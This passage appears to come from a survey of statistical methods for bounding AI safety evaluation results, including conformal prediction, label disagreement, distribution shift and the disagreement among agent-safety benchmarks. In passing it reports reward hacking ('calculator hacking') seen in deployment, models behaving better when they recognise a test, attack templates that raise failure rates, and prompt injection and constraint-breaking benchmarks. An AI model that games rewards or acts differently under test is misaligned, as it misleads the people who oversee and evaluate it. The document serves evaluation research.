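Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage is low on the reasoning datasets because each has only about 200 responses. But the guarantee of split conformal prediction holds on average at any sample size, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. One possibility is that the method used some of the same responses both to fit its predictions and to calibrate them. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends the approach by combining intervals from several graders and recalibrating the result.

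Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied the same methods to graders that assess answers about images. They had 5,717 answers from 14 tasks, each with one person's rating from 1 to 5. Before adjustment, the average width ranged from 2.08 for a task about aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics, where the maximum possible is 4. They also grouped the tasks by difficulty and calibrated each group separately (the Mondrian method), which gave these adjusted intervals:

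| Tasks | Coverage, one threshold | Width | Coverage, separate thresholds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% | 3.55 | 97.5% | 2.96 |
| Medium | 99.1% | 3.60 | 98.7% | 3.49 |
| Hard | 96.7% | 3.63 | 98.2% | 3.78 |

Separate thresholds narrowed the intervals for easy tasks and widened them for hard ones. Coverage was far above the 90% target in every group, mostly because of the adjustment, and the hard-task intervals excluded almost no ratings.

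Like the earlier conformal sets for single items, these intervals do not bound a category's failure rate. Testers also cannot get an interval for a category's average rating by averaging the endpoints for single responses or dividing the width by √n. Independent errors largely cancel in an average, but if a grader rates every response half a point too high, the average is half a point too high too, however many responses there are.

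The graders in Kumar and colleagues' study made systematic errors. One, LLaVA-Critic, rated the worst answers 1.73 points too high on average and the best 0.74 points too low. To bound a category's score, testers need either human labels from that category or a calibration set of whole category scores, as Kargi and Salinas did with whole models.

### Disagreement among human graders

All these corrections move the machine's results towards human labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the corrected results. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. Sheng and colleagues average three people's ratings for the summaries, which hides how much the raters disagreed. For example, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3.

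A safety score can depend heavily on how the graders' labels are combined. Suppose three people grade the same 500 responses. All three call six responses unsafe, two of the three call another four unsafe, and only one calls another eight unsafe. The failure rate is 1.2% if the label must be unanimous, 2.0% by majority vote and 3.6% if one objection is enough. Grading more responses would narrow the interval around each rate but would not remove the differences between the rates.

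Using more graders per response can reduce the disagreement that comes from carelessness. But people may also disagree about what counts as unsafe, such as whether a general description of a fraud scheme counts as help with fraud. Hu's seven benchmarks define "unsafe" differently, and the study keeps those definitions by design. When people disagree about the definition, the testers need a more specific policy, or they can report the failure rate under each reasonable rule.

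Mistakes in the human labels also distort the machine's measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and people find all 20 but wrongly label 10 safe ones unsafe. A machine that catches 18 of the 20 and passes the 10 mislabeled responses would appear to have a sensitivity of 18/30, or 60%, when its true sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%.

Better labels may produce narrower intervals. Kumar and colleagues' intervals averaged 0.68 wide on Polaris, a set of image captions with labels averaged over several people, and 3.05 on their main dataset, with about 90% coverage on both. But captioning is also a single, well-defined task, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from having more graders. If all the graders share a bias, their averaged labels will be consistent but wrong, and conformal intervals based on them will have the stated coverage only for the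 biased labels.

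## Do the bounds hold when prompts, users, attackers or benchmarks change?

The bounds described so far assume that new items come from the same source as the tested ones. After a release, users may send a different mix of requests or phrase them differently, and some will look for weaknesses. Testers can correct for a changed mix of categories fairly easily. Most other changes require new data, and for some no sampling interval is valid.

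### A different mix of categories

Suppose that 20% of a product's harmful requests are type A1, 10% A2, 20% B1, 10% B2 and 40% B3. With these weights, the invented evaluation's failure rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.0%.

The usual variance formula gives a 95% half-width of 3.4 points, nearly three times that of the pooled average. B3, which has 40% of the weight, contributes 96% of the variance. The formula again treats B2 as having no error, which slightly understates the uncertainty.

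The shares are usually estimates too. If reviewers estimated them from a random sample of 200 harmful requests, the half-width would still round to 3.4 points. Adding 200 items to B3, with the same failure rate, would reduce the half-width to 1.6 points. Writing B3 items is therefore a better use of the testers' time than refining the shares.

Reweighting works only if reviewers and testers sort requests into categories the same way, the tested categories include every kind of request in use, and each category's failure rate is the same in use as in the test. The rates may not match if users phrase their requests differently. Suppose the test of B3 has 40 direct requests with one failure and 10 role-play requests with four. If half of the real B3 requests use role-play, B3's failure rate is about 21% instead of 10%, and the overall rate is 10.5% instead of 6.0%. The testers could reweight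 by style as well as by category, but they would have only 10 items from which to estimate the role-play rate.

### How much real traffic changes the rates

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured errors of this kind at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then estimated how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic.

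Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training objective instead of doing the task as intended). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining error then had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that behaved differently than in the real product. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is still much larger than the sampling error in the invented evaluation, where the interval of 3.7% ± 1.2 allows for a factor of 1.5 at most.

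Overall, the simulation did about as well as a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was better mainly when rates changed. Its forecast was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, so a changed mix of cases breaks its guarantee too. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it by weighting the calibration cases. Each case with input x gets the weight

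w(x) = (probability of x in use)/(probability of x in the calibration data).

This is called the likelihood ratio. As in hierarchical conformal prediction, the new case's weight goes to an infinite nonconformity score, and the threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. Coverage is then at least 1 − α if the ratio is correct and the change is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the probabilities of the outcomes for any given input stay the same.

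When only the mix of categories changes, the ratio is each category's share of use divided by its share of the test. In the example, a B3 item has a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and an A1 item has 0.5. For a new B3 request, passes make up 940 of the total weight of 1,008, or 93%, so a 95% set must contain both "pass" and "fail". The unweighted method would still report only "pass", which would be right for 94% of requests in the new mix.

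Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using a deliberately skewed test set and a 90% coverage target. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the correct weights. With weights, coverage varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influenced the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 270 instead of 1,000 for the example.

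The ratio is much harder to estimate for changes in wording. Analysts can train a classifier to distinguish prompts in use from test prompts and derive the ratio from its probabilities. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this with a few summary features, such as the lengths of the prompt and the response, but a correction based on these features can miss changes that don't affect them. According to *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), using the full text can make the weights so unequal that the set contains every possible output, which is valid but useless.

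### Uncertain weights and changed outcomes

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, deal with groups whose shares are uncertain. They calculate exact intervals for each group's share in the calibration data and in use, then report every outcome that some compatible set of weights would include. Coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ.

Here δ is the chance that some share lies outside its interval, τ measures how much the inputs have changed within groups, and κ measures how much the outcomes have changed for the same inputs. Analysts can choose δ, but they need labelled cases from the new conditions to put an upper limit on τ and κ.

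The experiments used language models as graders. Each conformal set contained "correct", "incorrect" or both, and the target coverage was 90%. In half of the 672 tests, only the proportions of known groups changed. In the other half, the calibration cases came from one kind of task and the test cases from another.

| What changed | Method | Average coverage | Tests with coverage below 90% | Average labels per set |
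|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | Unweighted | 95.4% | 44 of 336 | 1.65 |
| Group proportions | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 of 336 | 1.74 |
| Kind of task | Unweighted | 88.2% | 128 of 336 | 1.61 |
| Kind of task | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 of 336 | 1.87 |

A stricter unweighted threshold did almost as well as CS-WCP when only the proportions changed, with 16 tests below 90% and the same average set size. When the task changed, CS-WCP's sets contained little information. For comparison, a method that ignored the data and reported both labels 96.2% of the time and none otherwise would average 1.92 labels per set.

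Shihab and Afrin also prove that this problem is unavoidable if the outcomes can change arbitrarily. Without labels from the new conditions, any method that guarantees 90% coverage must then include, on average, at least 1.8 of the two possible labels in each prediction set.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If labelled outcomes keep arriving, a conformal method can learn from its recent errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error rate after every prediction:

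αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used to build the interval at time t, and errₜ is 1 if that interval missed and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005.

After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

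(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, because whenever αₜ falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which always contains the true value.

The guarantee applies to the average over a long period. If α₁ is also 0.10, the limit is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and one point after about 18,000. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the 18,000 to 1,900 but makes the intervals vary more in width. The guarantee is almost useless to a developer who forecasts one total per model release.

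Misses can also cluster. If a developer forecasts daily and releases a new version every 100 days, the intervals could miss on all of the first 10 days after each release and still have 90% coverage.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applied the method to hourly scores for 50 AI agents. The scores combine benchmark results (35%), adoption (25%), online sentiment (20%) and the state of each agent's software project (20%), so they measure general quality and popularity more than safety. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the actual coverage of the conformal intervals was within two percentage points of the stated level at every level tested.

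After a release of Windsurf, a coding agent, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Ordinary conformal intervals kept the same width, and their coverage fell. In quiet periods the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the ordinary ones.

The results for individual agents are less clear. The target coverage is 80%. In one part of the paper, five of the 50 agents have coverage below 75%, but in another, 11 of the 15 most volatile agents do, apparently with the same method.

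Adaptive methods suit a stream of scores that testers can soon check, but are less suited to rare harms in private conversations, where nobody may ever find out that a prediction was wrong.

### Social pressure in the prompt

A change in context can break a guarantee even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated conformal sets to a 90% coverage target using the answers each model gave alone. The models then saw the same questions after a made-up conversation in which six other participants answered. The participants were all wrong, all right or mixed, and each version came with and without an appeal to authority.

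Coverage fell to 73.9% when the participants were unanimously wrong, and rose to about 94% in the mixed and unanimously right versions. These figures are for the versions without the appeal to authority, but adding it made little difference.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor, then applied pressure only to the 10% of questions where it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A developer who monitored only overall coverage could easily miss the attack.

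They examined several remedies:

- Weighted conformal prediction had no effect. The questions were the same in both conditions, so every weight was 1.
- With a separate threshold for each model, one model stayed at 90%, but the others had coverage of 61%, 72% and 74%.
- With a stricter target of 95%, coverage under pressure was about 86%.
- Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

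Recalibration works only if the developer knows what pressure the model will face. Weighting could work in principle if the conversation counted as part of the input, but the attacker can change the conversation after the developer has estimated the weights.

A stress test may still help people choose between models. The models that most often switched from their own answer to the group's tended to lose the most coverage, and this pattern mostly carried over from one type of task to another. None of the tasks involved harmful requests, so the size of the effect on refusals is unknown.

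### Attackers, tuning and recognised tests

A sampling interval applies only to items that someone chose without knowing how the model would respond. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that weighted conformal prediction for ordinary covariate shift has the same limitation, because the new distribution must be fixed in advance and cannot depend on the data.

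Attackers who adapt can push the failure rate above the interval. Suppose someone finds a template that makes the model comply with every A1 request. If 10% of A1 requests in use then include it, the failure rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. The original interval of 2.9% to 7.1% may have correctly described the test's population, but it can't be used to predict whether anyone will find such a template or how widely it will spread.

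Testers can still bound the success rate of a specified attack. They choose requests at random, give the attack the same number of attempts on each, and count a request as a failure if any attempt succeeds. The exact bounds for small categories then apply to the attack's success rate on requests of that kind. A better attack or more attempts would require a new test.

Developers can make a test unrepresentative by tuning to it. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, tests each on 400 items and releases the one with the fewest failures. If the results are independent, the chosen version will have an observed rate of about 3.1% on average. Its exact 95% upper bound will be below the true rate 51% of the time, when this should happen at most 5% of the time. Using the same 400 items for every version would make the results more alike and the effect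 smaller. Testing the chosen version on new items written after the choice avoids the problem, as it does for the best category in a table.

Training on the test items is worse, because the model can learn to pass those items without becoming safer on others. Such training can happen by accident. Yu and colleagues warn that models trained on most of the internet may already have seen items meant to be held out.

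A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognised 60% of the items in the invented evaluation and never failed on those, all 37 failures came from the other 40%. Its failure rate on requests it did not recognise as tests would then be about 9%. If it recognised every item, the results would give no direct evidence about that rate, however many items there were.

More realistic items reduce this problem. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models treated the simulated conversations as tests about as often as they did real traffic, and much less often than they did traditional evaluations.

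### Four benchmarks, four rankings

Even without attackers or tuning, another benchmark can give a very different picture. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The failure rates for six of the models were:

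| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Sampling error cannot explain these differences. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval is 98% to 100% on AgentDojo and 0% to 7% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection.

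Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For the 11 models with complete results, they report a W of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.94. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Both values are below 0.25, the average for four unrelated rankings, so there is no sign of agreement.

This does not prove that the benchmarks are unrelated. With 11 models, the average correlation between rankings would have to be nearly 0.3 to be statistically significant. InjecAgent also added almost no information, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unreliable small comparisons can be. The rank correlation between two safety measures was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18.

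The scores of 100% on AgentDojo could reflect a fault in the set-up rather than real vulnerability. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because the models' rankings were similar across most of the benchmark's simulated workplaces, but a fault that affected every workplace would produce the same pattern.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a larger comparison of model rankings on 56 benchmarks, also found weak agreement in some areas. Rankings on benchmarks of the same ability usually agreed, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. The study does not take this as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts.

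A total from one benchmark, with its interval, is an estimate for that benchmark's kind of item and should be labeled that narrowly. For example, a score should be called "failure rate on InjecAgent" rather than "vulnerability to prompt injection", which is much broader than the items support. Averaging several benchmarks broadens the test but makes the result depend on which ones the analyst includes. With equal weights for all four benchmarks, Qwen 3.5 Plus appears safer than Claude Opus 4.6, with an average failure rate of 22.5% compared with 29.5%. Without AgentDojo, the order reverses, with Qwen at 13.3% and Claude at 6.0%.
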